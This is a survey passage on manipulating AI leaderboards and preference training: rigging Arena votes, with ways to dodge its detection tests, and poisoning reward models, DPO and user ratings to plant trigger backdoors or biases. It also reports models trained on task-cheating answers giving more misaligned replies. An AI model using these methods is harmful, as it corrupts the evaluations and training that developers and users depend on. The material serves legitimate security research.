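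Detecting collusion also requires overlap, because two annotators who never judge the same comparison leave no direct evidence of agreement. Suppose honest pairs of annotators agree 70% of the time and colluding pairs 95%. On 20 shared comparisons, colluders would typically agree on 19. An honest pair has a 0.8% chance of agreeing on at least 19, so among 1,000 honest annotators, who form 499,500 pairs, about 3,800 pairs would do so by chance. With 50 shared comparisons and a cutoff of 48 agreements, only about two honest pairs would reach the cutoff.

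Reward-model data often contain just one judgment per comparison, so this much overlap would be expensive. The calculation also assumes that all honest pairs agree equally often, but people with similar tastes agree more. Careful colluders would coordinate only on the few comparisons that matter to them.

A platform could separate communication from shared taste by randomly showing two annotators slightly different versions of the same comparison. If one annotator's choices depended on the version that only the other had seen, the two would almost certainly be communicating. But this test would miss annotators who had agreed in advance to always prefer answers that recommend a certain product, because each could follow the rule alone. Their choices would look like those of two people who honestly liked the product.

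## Vote rigging on public AI leaderboards

Arena is the closest AI equivalent of a ranked game ladder. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed chatbots answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site then reveals the chatbots' names, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the rankings, and visitors may vote as often as they like.

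Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Under its policy, it lists a new chatbot only after at least 1,000 votes (Arena, 2026). It usually gives every public chatbot the same chance of appearing, but it shows new and leading ones more often and corrects for this when calculating scores.

A high rank on Arena is good advertising. Arena sells evaluations, and its customers include the developers it ranks. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026.

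An Arena visitor can decide a result with one click but can't choose which two chatbots appear and doesn't know their names. Someone who wants to favour a particular chatbot therefore has to recognise it from its answer.

### Recognising a chatbot by its answers

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), three of whom belonged to the Chatbot Arena team, tested how hard this is in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. Chatbots word their answers differently, so the researchers collected sample answers from 22 chatbots and trained simple classifiers to tell a target chatbot from the rest. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers were more than 95% accurate for most of the chatbots.

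The researchers then simulated an attack offline, using 1.67 million past votes. The simulated attacker voted for the target whenever the classifier identified it and otherwise did not vote. Lifting a chatbot from second place to first took 696 votes, and lifting another from fifth to first took 3,127. Chatbots near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. One rose four places from 129th with 381 votes.

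These counts leave out most of the attacker's work. With about 130 chatbots paired at random, each appears in about one battle in 65. Moving from fifth place to first therefore took 206,000 interactions, meaning prompts submitted with or without a vote. At one a minute, that would take one person 143 days without a break. Votes from a single account would also be conspicuous, since the 477,322 users in the data cast an average of 3.5 votes each.

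Even with 95% accuracy, the classifier could raise more false alarms than correct detections in random battles. The researchers measured that accuracy on test sets in which half the answers came from the target, but the target would appear in only about 15 of 1,000 random battles. If the classifier wrongly reported the target in 5% of the others, it would raise about 49 false alarms. The resulting votes would go to more or less random chatbots, adding noise without undoing the attack. But the published counts seem to leave out these mistakes, so an operator would see several times as many suspicious votes as the counts suggest.

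### Votes between two other chatbots

An attacker can raise a target chatbot's score by voting in battles between other chatbots, because a Bradley-Terry fit calculates all the scores together. Suppose the target, T, has battled only chatbot A and won half the time. The fit then gives T and A equal scores. If A has split 100 votes evenly with chatbot B, ten false votes for A change that record to 60–50 and put A 32 points above B. T rises with A, although none of the false votes involved T. A false vote can also help T by lowering a rival's score. If the chatbot ranked just above T loses to a third chatbot, T may overtake it.

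*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces two strategies that use such votes, which it calls "omnipresent" rigging. One requires the record of past votes. For each new pair, the attacker calculates how every possible vote would change the gap between the target and the chatbot one place above it, then casts the vote that most helps the target. The other requires only the public scores, from which the attacker estimates these changes using Elo's formula. In effect, the attacker votes against whichever chatbot in the pair has a score closer to the target's.

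The researchers tested these strategies on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 chatbots. If the attacker always knew which chatbots were answering, 20,000 new votes raised a target by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only on the target. In one demonstration, the chatbot Phi-3-small rose 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes would have raised it by one.

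The average target started in about 92nd place, so the experiment is weak evidence of how easily the same votes would change the top ranks. But the attack was fairly robust. The target gained five or six places even if it never appeared in a new battle, and adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place. If the attacker couldn't identify the chatbots in half of the battles, the gain fell to between four and six places.

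Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic test in which a classifier had to recognise 25 chatbots from their answers. On average, an attacker with the past votes raised the target by about five places, and an attacker with only the public scores raised it by about three. An attacker who always recognised the target, and voted only when it appeared, raised it by about two. The test used only about 23,000 past votes, so each new vote counted for more than it would on the full leaderboard.

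### Two ways of counting votes

The vote totals in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker enters as a vote, while Huang, Nasr and colleagues call it an interaction. Among 129 chatbots, a given target appears in about 310 of 20,000 random battles. To gain four places, the target-only attacker therefore used 20,000 votes by Min and colleagues' count, or about 310 by Huang, Nasr and colleagues' count. The second figure is close to the 381 votes that raised the 129th-place chatbot four places.

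An attacker who votes only on the target model needs about 5,000 battles to gain one place but casts only about 80 false votes. An omnipresent attacker needs about 2,000 battles per place and may cast a false vote in almost every one. Limiting the number of prompts therefore hinders the target-only attacker more, but the omnipresent attacker leaves more false votes for the operator to find.

### Defences in the simulations

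Min and colleagues tested three defences. The first suspends accounts that keep giving the same response. This works against target-only attackers, who abstain from most battles. Even a rule that allowed 100 identical responses in a row removed 80% of their gain. However, attackers can avoid suspension by casting random votes when the target is absent.

The second defence is a statistical test that compares an account's votes with those of normal users. It detected the omnipresent attacker who used past votes. But when this attacker cast about 20% of their votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its gain. The version of the attack that used public scores was hard to detect even without normal votes mixed in.

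The third defence discards votes against strong favourites. When the researchers threw out every loss by a chatbot with more than a 70% chance of winning, omnipresent attackers still gained six or seven places. The filter would also distort honest results, because a chatbot that really wins 75% of its battles against another would have all its wins counted and none of its losses, making it look far stronger than it is.

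Huang, Nasr and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own test for unusual voting. An attacker can look like an honest voter by following the public ranking on every pair that doesn't include the target chatbot. The researchers proposed publishing slightly wrong scores, so that anyone who copied them would vote differently from real users. More noise made attackers easier to catch, but it also put more chatbots in the wrong order on the public leaderboard.

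### How few votes can change first place

In these simulations, attackers add votes to a fixed record. Oyarhoseini and colleagues instead asked how many recorded comparisons someone would have to change to replace the leader. Their method estimates how much each comparison contributes to the gap between two competitors, changes the most influential ones, and recalculates the scores to check the result. They applied it to sports as well as AI.

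Huang, Shen and colleagues had earlier used a similar method, for deletions only, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). The table gives the number of changes each team needed to replace the top-ranked model.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Flips (Oyarhoseini) | Deletions (Oyarhoseini) | Deletions (Huang, Shen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
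| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | about 29,850 | 25 | 50 | 28 |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 12 | 179 | 18 |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 15 | 24 | 17 |
| Men's professional tennis | 278 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 46 | 92 | 92 |

The two teams' deletion counts differ on several datasets, and neither paper explains why. Both methods find a set of deletions that works, but not necessarily the smallest one, so the lower count is the better estimate of the minimum needed.

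First place is easy to change when the top two are nearly tied. The average chatbot in the human Arena data has about 1,800 votes, so one flipped vote moves its score by about 0.4 points. A lead that three flips can overturn is therefore only a point or two, far less than the score's standard error of about 8 points. First place is also fragile in basketball, where fifteen games out of 109,892 decide which NBA team comes first because the best teams' records are so close.

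Surprising results affect ratings the most. As in chess, a loss to a much weaker opponent counts for nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal one. The two votes that Huang, Shen and colleagues deleted were losses by one version of GPT-4 to chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. Deleting them moved it from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4.

The MT-Bench ranking was much harder to change. MT-Bench compares six chatbots on 80 questions designed to separate strong models from weak ones. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that these questions and the expert judges make the ranking more stable. The questions, or the small number of chatbots, may matter more than the experts, because changing the leader still required deleting 40 of 2,400 judgments (1.7%) when an AI model judged the answers instead.

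Real voters don't have the power these methods assume, because they can only add votes and can't choose which pair they vote on. Even the nine added votes that changed the leader in the Arena data were on hand-picked pairs. Huang, Nasr and colleagues needed 696 votes and 45,000 interactions to lift a chatbot from second place to first, although their dataset was also about 30 times as large.

In another experiment, Oyarhoseini and colleagues gave the attacker conditions closer to a real voter's. The attacker saw a stream of random pairs and could vote on each one or skip it, but always knew which chatbots were competing. The team's strategy took about 74 actions on average to move a target across a chosen rank, compared with about 92 for one of Min and colleagues' strategies. It needed fewer actions because it recalculated, after each vote, which rival the target had to overtake next.

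### What confidence intervals change

A confidence interval shows how far a score might be off because of chance. If the intervals of the top two chatbots overlap, readers have little reason to care which comes first. A rigged one-point lead would then be of little use, except to an advertiser who quotes only the rank.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured how much harder it is to create a convincing lead, meaning that the lower-ranked competitor moves so far ahead that the two 95% confidence intervals no longer overlap. In the Arena data, one flip was enough to swap the chatbots in 22nd and 23rd place, but a convincing lead took 12. In MT-Bench, swapping second and third place took 7 flips, and a convincing lead took 33. On average, the stricter standard required 13 times as many changes. The researchers chose the pair in each dataset that was closest to meeting this standard, so these results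 do not show how hard it would be to create a convincing lead in first place.

Arena also publishes an approximate ranking based on confidence intervals. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that deleting a few votes could change this ranking too, for example by turning a sole leader into one of several.

Intervals keep readers from making too much of chance differences, but they don't detect false votes. An attacker's votes even narrow the intervals, as in the example of two weakly linked groups of chatbots.

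### Testing many variants in private

Developers can also raise their rank without false votes. Arena lets them test unreleased chatbots under code names, see the scores privately and decide which one to release. In April 2025, Singh and colleagues criticised this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Cohere, which led the study, has its own chatbots on Arena. The Decoder reports that Singh and colleagues counted at least 27 private variants from Meta between January and March 2025, before Meta released Llama 4. Google had ten and Amazon had seven.

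Singh and colleagues noticed that Arena seemed to show their chatbot less often than others. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, they say they asked the organisers about this in November 2024 and learned that some developers were testing several variants. They believed Arena had told only a few developers about this option. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025.

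The two sides also disagree about how much a developer gains. According to The Decoder, Singh and colleagues found that entering ten variants could add about 100 points to the published score, even if the variants were almost identical. Arena answered that this number came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived.

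A calculation supports Arena's estimate of the effect of luck. With 1,000 votes per variant, a score has a standard error of about 11 points, so the luckiest of ten identical variants would score about 17 points too high on average. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, the luckiest would score about 14 points too high, which is close to Arena's estimate. For the best of ten to gain 100 points, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. Luck can't produce that much variation after 1,000 votes, so most of the difference would have to be real.

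If the variants really differ, however, new votes will not remove the gain, because voters prefer the winning variant. Arena considers it good that testing helps developers find their best model. The objection is then about fairness and what the score measures. A developer with 27 attempts can fit a chatbot to Arena voters' tastes more closely than one with a single attempt, and those tastes may differ from what makes a chatbot useful elsewhere.

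A game player who opens several accounts and keeps only the best one benefits from luck in the same way. With K = 32, the ratings of equally strong accounts vary with a standard deviation of about 53 points, so the best of ten would be about 82 points too high. The gain is much larger than for ten identical chatbots because an Elo rating depends mostly on recent games. The player can also keep the rating by not playing again. On Arena, a developer can withdraw an unreleased variant but cannot stop the testing of a public chatbot once it begins.

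The comparison between a developer's chatbot variants and a player's multiple accounts fails when the variants differ in quality, because the accounts all belong to the same person. A developer with several different chatbots is more like a club that holds private trials and sends its best player to the tournament. The club isn't cheating, but its result reflects its best player more than its usual standard.

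### Unequal data and retired chatbots

Singh and colleagues also argued that large developers get more data from Arena. They estimated that chatbots from OpenAI and Google received 61.4% of the data, according to The Decoder. In one of their experiments, training on more Arena data improved a model's results on Arena-style comparisons but slightly worsened them on another benchmark. Arena objected that the comparisons used a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. It also said that it shows the best chatbots more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users.

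Another complaint was that Arena had withdrawn 205 of 243 chatbots without explanation and had officially marked only 47 as retired. Withdrawing a chatbot can affect the others' scores because all the scores are calculated together. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential chatbot and all its votes from the Arena data, 28 others changed rank, one of them by ten places. Removing a chatbot and its votes is more drastic than retiring it, which only stops it from appearing in new battles.

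Arena has since accepted some of the criticism. Its April 2026 policy explicitly allows all developers to test multiple variants, and it now keeps a public list of retired chatbots. If a developer tested a chatbot privately before releasing it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. This corrects for the part of the gain that came from luck, but developers who test more variants still have an advantage.

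### Arena's controls and known cases

Huang, Nasr and colleagues judge a control by how much it adds to the cost of an attack. If an attacker needs N actions and each account allows m, the cost is

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost per account) + N × (cost per action) + (cost of the classifier),

where ⌈N/m⌉ is the number of accounts, rounded up. Without any controls, the classifier is almost the only expense, and the researchers' own cost at most $440 to train. A limit of 100 interactions per account would force the attacker who needed 206,000 interactions to use 2,060 accounts. These would be Sybil accounts, meaning many accounts run by one person who poses as many.

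Requiring a login makes each account more expensive, especially if it needs a phone number, and a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated visitors, does the same for each action. The researchers also suggest rejecting repeated prompts. They estimate that training a classifier for a new prompt costs about $2.20, which would add about $450,000 to the cost of the same attack. But the classifier that Min and colleagues built worked on prompts it had never seen, so the real cost could be far lower.

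According to Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users when they began working with it in 2024. They wrote in 2025 that Arena was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA. It is unclear how far Arena has carried out these plans. It offers a login on its front page but does not say there whether voters need one. Its April 2026 policy covers how the site samples and lists chatbots, but none of these controls.

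The same paper includes a statement from the Chatbot Arena team that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, because although the team was best placed to notice an attack, an attacker who mixed in enough normal votes could have escaped the kinds of tests described above. Both groups of researchers ran their attacks on copies of the data, so their results show only what an attacker could do.

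In the best-documented case of a developer gaming Arena, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 optimised for the site. The Decoder reports that Meta acknowledged this after users complained. The ordinary version scored much lower when Meta submitted it. Tests for false votes would not have caught the optimisation, because visitors had voted for the answers they preferred.

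## False comparisons in reward-model training

A reward model scores answers by their text, so false comparisons can teach it to overrate a whole kind of answer, whereas false votes on a leaderboard change the scores of particular chatbots. An attacker might use false comparisons to try to make a chatbot give longer answers, praise a company or help with crimes.

Some attackers want to change the chatbot's responses to every prompt, while others want a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain word or phrase, called the trigger. Either way, the false comparisons must first distort the reward model, and the distorted scores must then change what the chatbot writes. Several experiments found large damage at one of these stages and much less at the other.

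### Teaching a habit

Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that label flips can make a chatbot wordier. Longer answers cost more, because AI companies usually charge by the token (a word or part of one). They used a public dataset of 330,000 comparisons in which annotators had chosen the less harmful of two answers. They flipped the labels on 5% of the dataset, choosing from pairs in which the shorter answer had won. They favoured pairs with a large gap in length and a small gap in harmlessness, so that the flips would change little besides the preference for length.

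The attack changed the reward model only modestly. It scored the longer of two test answers higher 50% of the time, up from 42% before the attack, and its accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell by one percentage point, to 69%. The chatbot changed more. Its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and it wrote a longer answer than the unpoisoned chatbot for 73% of prompts. In a second experiment, the researchers flipped labels to favour answers with exclamation marks, and the share of answers containing them rose from 1.7% to 76%.

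A small bias in the reward model can have such an effect because it applies to every answer. If extra length slightly raises each score, training pushes the chatbot toward longer answers on every prompt, and these small pushes add up.

Random flips were less effective than carefully selected ones. When the researchers flipped the same number of labels at random among pairs in which the shorter answer had won, the average answer grew to only 74 tokens. Harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% after the careful selection, which made the random flips easier to notice.

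*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a narrower attack, which aims to make the reward model score particular target answers higher or lower than other answers from the same source. One method flips the comparisons that most resemble the target. In a test on safety training with a 7-billion-parameter model, flipping 0.3% of the labels produced a success rate of nearly 100%. The poisoned reward model also significantly affected the chatbot trained with it.

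The 0.3% figure is their most extreme result. They also attacked reward models for simulated robots, video games and product recommendations, where many successful attacks needed between 1% and 10% of the labels and success varied widely. A few false comparisons can move a narrow target, such as a weakly linked group of chatbots, because few honest comparisons affect it.

Attackers can also target one quality of a reward model and leave the rest alone. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They picked out 32 safety-related features from more than 16,000 in reward models trained on about 102,000 comparisons. They then swapped the winning and losing answers in the pairs where the winning answer showed these features most strongly. Reward models trained on the altered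 data scored substantially lower on a safety test but almost the same on ordinary chat, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed the attack.

### A backdoor that fades on the way to the chatbot

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to make a trigger word switch off a chatbot's safety training for any request. They used about 42,500 comparisons published by the AI developer Anthropic. In a random share of them, they added the trigger to the end of the prompt and reversed the label, so that the more harmful answer was marked as preferred.

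When the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the comparisons (212), the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model on prompts with the trigger fell from 73% to 43%, so it usually scored the harmful answer higher. When they poisoned 10%, accuracy fell to 27%, about what completely reversing the model's judgements would produce. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74% throughout, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

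The backdoor appeared in the finished chatbot only when the researchers poisoned 5% of the comparisons, ten times the share that broke the reward model. During reinforcement learning the chatbot writes new answers, which the attacker can neither choose nor label. If few prompts contain the trigger, the chatbot also gets few chances to earn a high score for a harmful answer. Rando and Tramèr suggest that this kind of training also resists poisoning because honest annotators disagree so often that it has to tolerate wrong labels.

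A second round of reinforcement learning lowered the threshold to 3%, although the backdoor was weaker than with 5%. An attack limited to prompts about murder also worked at 3% but carried over poorly to other topics. Doubling the size of the chatbot did not change the threshold.

The experiment made the attack easier by using the same prompts to train the reward model and the chatbot, as Anthropic had done. If a developer used fresh prompts for reinforcement learning, the trigger would probably never appear, and the reward model's error would be unlikely to reach the chatbot.

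A trigger can be an ordinary word. Wang and colleagues used questions beginning with "How", which were already in the data, so they only had to flip labels. Their chatbot gave longer answers than the unpoisoned one to 70% of these questions. It also did so for 54% of other prompts, so the effect partly spread to prompts without the trigger. A common trigger is harder to find in the data than a planted word, but ordinary users will often activate it by accident.

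### Training rounds that amplify the effect

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, studied a more powerful attacker, who adds new comparisons and writes some of the answers to make a chatbot praise or criticise a chosen name. They tested six names, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, each with praise and with criticism. They added 3,500 comparisons (1%) to a dataset of 349,000, and 2,000 (4.6%) to another of 44,000. Another language model wrote the poisoned answers by imitating good answers from the dataset.

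The poisoned reward models scored these machine-written answers above the original winners 80% to 95% of the time. The attack explains only part of this result on the larger dataset, which comes from Reddit discussions, because an unpoisoned reward model already put the machine-written answers first 65% of the time. On the smaller dataset, an unpoisoned model did so only 22% of the time, so the attack explains most of the result there.

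The researchers then trained chatbots with a simple form of reinforcement learning called best-of-N. The chatbot wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the chatbot trained on the chosen answers. The researchers repeated this three times.

This procedure can amplify a rare habit very quickly. Suppose the chatbot mentions Coca Cola in 1% of its answers and the reward model always puts those answers first. The chance that at least one of 32 answers mentions it is

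1 − 0.99³² = 0.28,

so 28% of the winning answers would contain the name. If the chatbot then mentioned it that often, nearly every winner in the following round would. Real reward models are less consistent, but in most of the experiments a single round doubled the frequency of the wanted answers.

After three rounds, Baumgärtner and colleagues counted 18 of the 24 attacks as successful, meaning that the answers the attacker wanted had become steadily more common and made up at least 10% of the total. Praise worked best. On the smaller dataset, the chatbot praised the chosen name in answer to at least 95% of prompts for all six names, even when the praise was irrelevant to the question. An attacker would probably consider such frequent praise a failure, since any user would notice it. Criticism was harder to induce, and in five cases it appeared in at most 3% of the chatbot's answers.

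The chatbot had also trained directly on the poisoned answers before the first round, so it had learned to mention the name both from those answers and from the poisoned reward model. To separate the two effects, the researchers let an unpoisoned reward model choose among the poisoned chatbot's answers. This model picked few answers that mentioned the name until most of the chatbot's answers did, so the poisoned reward model caused most of the amplification in the early rounds.

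### Attacks on direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model, so a false preference affects the chatbot directly. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) repeated the trigger attack with DPO on the same Anthropic data. They trained a chatbot on the clean comparisons, then poisoned the pairs whose two responses it distinguished most clearly.

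When the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the pairs in this way, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the chatbot's answers to prompts with the trigger at 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. When they picked the pairs at random, they needed eight times as many, or 4%, to reach the same rating. Careful selection had not helped Rando and Tramèr, who found that poisoning the most harmful conversations worked about as well as poisoning random ones.

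The widely quoted figure of 0.5% depends on a trigger in the prompt and an attacker who can train a copy of the chatbot. The most effective pairs also differ between models. Two of the chatbots had only 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs in common, and a third shared almost none with either. An attacker who chose pairs using the wrong model would therefore lose most of the advantage.

Flipping labels was far less effective without a trigger. Flipping a carefully chosen 25% of the labels did about as much harm as flipping 50% at random, which leaves the comparisons with no information about which answers are safer. The 0.3% that Wu and colleagues needed is consistent with this, because they wanted a reward model to misjudge particular answers. Pathmanathan and colleagues wanted to make a chatbot harmful in general, against the evidence of all the honest comparisons.

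The damage also depends on β, the constant in DPO's formula for an answer's score. Raising the score by one unit requires making the answer 7 times as likely if β is 0.5, and 22,000 times as likely if β is 0.1. A low β therefore lets training pull the chatbot further from its starting point, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower β made the attack stronger.

A chatbot can learn the false preference without acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two chatbots by DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. In a test of this preference, the rate at which one chatbot favoured the attacker's answers rose from 6.5% to 98.7%, and the other's rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. Yet when given new prompts, both wrote such answers much less often than they had favoured them in the test.

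This is probably because DPO rewards the gap in likelihood between two answers. Training can widen that gap by making the rejected answer a thousand times less likely while the chosen one stays as unlikely as before. The chatbot then favours the chosen answer in any test that compares the two, although it would hardly ever write either. An evaluation that measures only preferences would therefore overstate this kind of damage.

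### How much one flip can do

These experiments searched for effective flips by trial and error and by rules of thumb. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) worked out the effect of a single flip in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. "Offline" means the developer trains on a fixed set of comparisons collected in advance. They studied DPO for a simplified chatbot whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of fixed features of the text.

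A comparison pulls the weights towards the winner's features, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the other result. Flipping the label changes this pull by

β × (features of the winner − features of the loser),

whatever the model has learned so far, just as reversing a chess result always moves a rating by K.

The attacker can therefore choose a target, calculate how strongly the honest comparisons would pull the model away from it, and look for flips that cancel this pull. Suppose 100 comparisons each pair an answer that recommends a product with an equally good one that does not, and each side has won 50. The attacker wants the recommendation to win 75% of the time. At that target, each of the 50 wins pulls upwards by 0.25 and each of the 50 losses pulls downwards by 0.75, for a net downward pull of 25. Flipping a loss removes a downward pull of 0.75 and adds an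 upward pull of 0.25, a change of 1, so the attack takes 25 flips and changes the record to 75 wins and 25 losses.

Real answers differ in many features at once, so a flip that helps with the product may also change the preferred length or tone. The attacker has to find a set of flips whose side effects cancel out. Yang and colleagues show that this is a hard combinatorial problem in general, and that some targets cannot be reached by any set of flips. They propose two methods. One treats the task as a search for short vectors in a lattice, and the other adds flips one at a time, always choosing the one that best matches the change still needed. They tested both on artificial data and on features from the Reddit comparisons. The step-by-step method worked much better when the flips had clearly different effects.

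They also prove that the attack needs at least G/(2β) flips, where G is the size of the pull that the attacker must cancel. Since G adds up the pulls of all the comparisons, doubling a dataset without changing its make-up roughly doubles both G and the minimum number of flips. According to Yang and colleagues, there was a similar result in earlier theory for attackers who add comparisons, where the number added has to grow in proportion to the dataset.

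The proof relies on the simplified model. In a real network, the effect of a flip changes during training, so an attacker could not plan the whole set exactly. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), which analysed added comparisons under similar assumptions, also leaves open whether its attacks would work on more general models. The minimum is probably more useful to defenders than the methods are to attackers, because defenders can use it to show that a given number of flips cannot succeed.

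### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Many chatbots let users rate answers, and developers may train on the ratings. Users cannot edit the answers, but they can influence them through the prompt. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that exploits this. The attacker asks the chatbot to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs up when the false one appears. If the developer trains on these ratings, the chatbot may repeat the false statement to people who only ask about the subject.

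The researchers invented an animal called a wag and mixed 200 poisoned ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on them with KTO, a method similar to DPO that learns from single ratings instead of pairs. In a multiple-choice test, the chatbot chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to each prompt. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

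Multiple-choice tests make the attack look stronger than it is. When the researchers asked what a wag was without offering choices, the chatbot went back to its old answer, even when 40% of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. With 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time, but an outsider is unlikely to supply half of a developer's ratings.

The attack worked much better on computer code. With only 200 poisoned ratings, the chatbot left out a standard security check in 60% of the programs it wrote for the test. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to bring out something a chatbot already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it has learned. This result is more worrying than the one with the imaginary animal, because a programmer might copy the code without noticing the flaw.

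DPO was harder to poison than KTO. With DPO, the researchers report effects of only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers, though they call these results comparable to those with KTO.

They also varied the number of honest ratings. In a test with false financial news, the chatbot chose the false headline 34% of the time before poisoning and 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 honest ones. They conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share.

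This can probably be reconciled with the arithmetic of ratings, in which the attacker's share decides how far a score moves. Few of the 10,000 ordinary ratings can have concerned the stock market that week, and ratings of poems or recipes do not contradict a false headline, so the attacker's share of the relevant ratings was probably close to 100%. The same attack should be much harder on a subject that thousands of honest users rate every day.

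### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Honest examples normally dilute false ones, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding honest examples made a backdoor stronger. In those experiments, the models learned by imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning) rather than from comparisons.

In one experiment, researchers told a small language model to always answer in German and then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it did not.

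Longer training does not explain the change, because training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German. The trigger was necessary, since the German disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the lists.

The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained a model on answers that cheated on a task's marking scheme, paired with an instruction that openly asked for cheating. Under that instruction, the model then gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions, up from 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples were of this kind and the rest were normal answers paired with a normal instruction, the rate was 15.7%. Under the normal instruction it stayed at 4.5%, so testing without the cheating instruction would have missed the increase.

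Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a series of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always appear together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training attaches the German mostly to the task, which is the larger feature, and nothing shows in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the hidden habit that appears when someone uses the trigger is

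L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attaching the habit to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) would leave L at 0.03.

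The experiments broadly agree with the formula. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed the German completely. However, the formula cannot explain why one model learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. In most runs that adjusted all of that model's weights, the backdoor disappeared again as training continued.

Nobody has shown the same effect with comparisons. Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so a trigger in the prompt can favour one answer only by changing which features the model rewards. Honest pairs without the trigger could still help the attacker by teaching the model to score harmful answers lower when the trigger is absent, which confines the backdoor to prompts that contain it. Whether these pairs could also strengthen the backdoor is unknown. If they can, a developer who tested a suspicious batch of comparisons by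 training on it alone might wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

### What a crowd worker could do

Most of the attackers in these experiments have more power than someone who earns money by comparing answers.

| Attacker | Control over prompts and answers | Labels they can falsify | Closest experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who can edit the stored data | None needed, though some add a trigger to the prompt | Any | Wang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, Pathmanathan and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, Shi and colleagues |
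| A contributor to a public dataset | Writes answers | Those on the pairs they add | Baumgärtner and colleagues |
| An annotator who writes prompts | Writes prompts but not answers | Those on their own pairs | Rando and Tramèr |
| A user who rates answers | Writes prompts and so influences answers | Their own ratings | Hillel and colleagues |
| A crowd worker with assigned pairs | None | Those on the assigned pairs | Random flips by Wang and colleagues, and tests with partial access by Wu and colleagues |

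Several of these attackers could exist in practice. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a company that trains chatbots for customers and secretly reverses the labels on one topic, an attack that requires no annotators. The annotators who labeled Anthropic's data wrote their own prompts, so one of them could have planted a trigger. The Reddit dataset takes its labels from upvotes and downvotes, so anyone with enough accounts could have written answers and voted for them.

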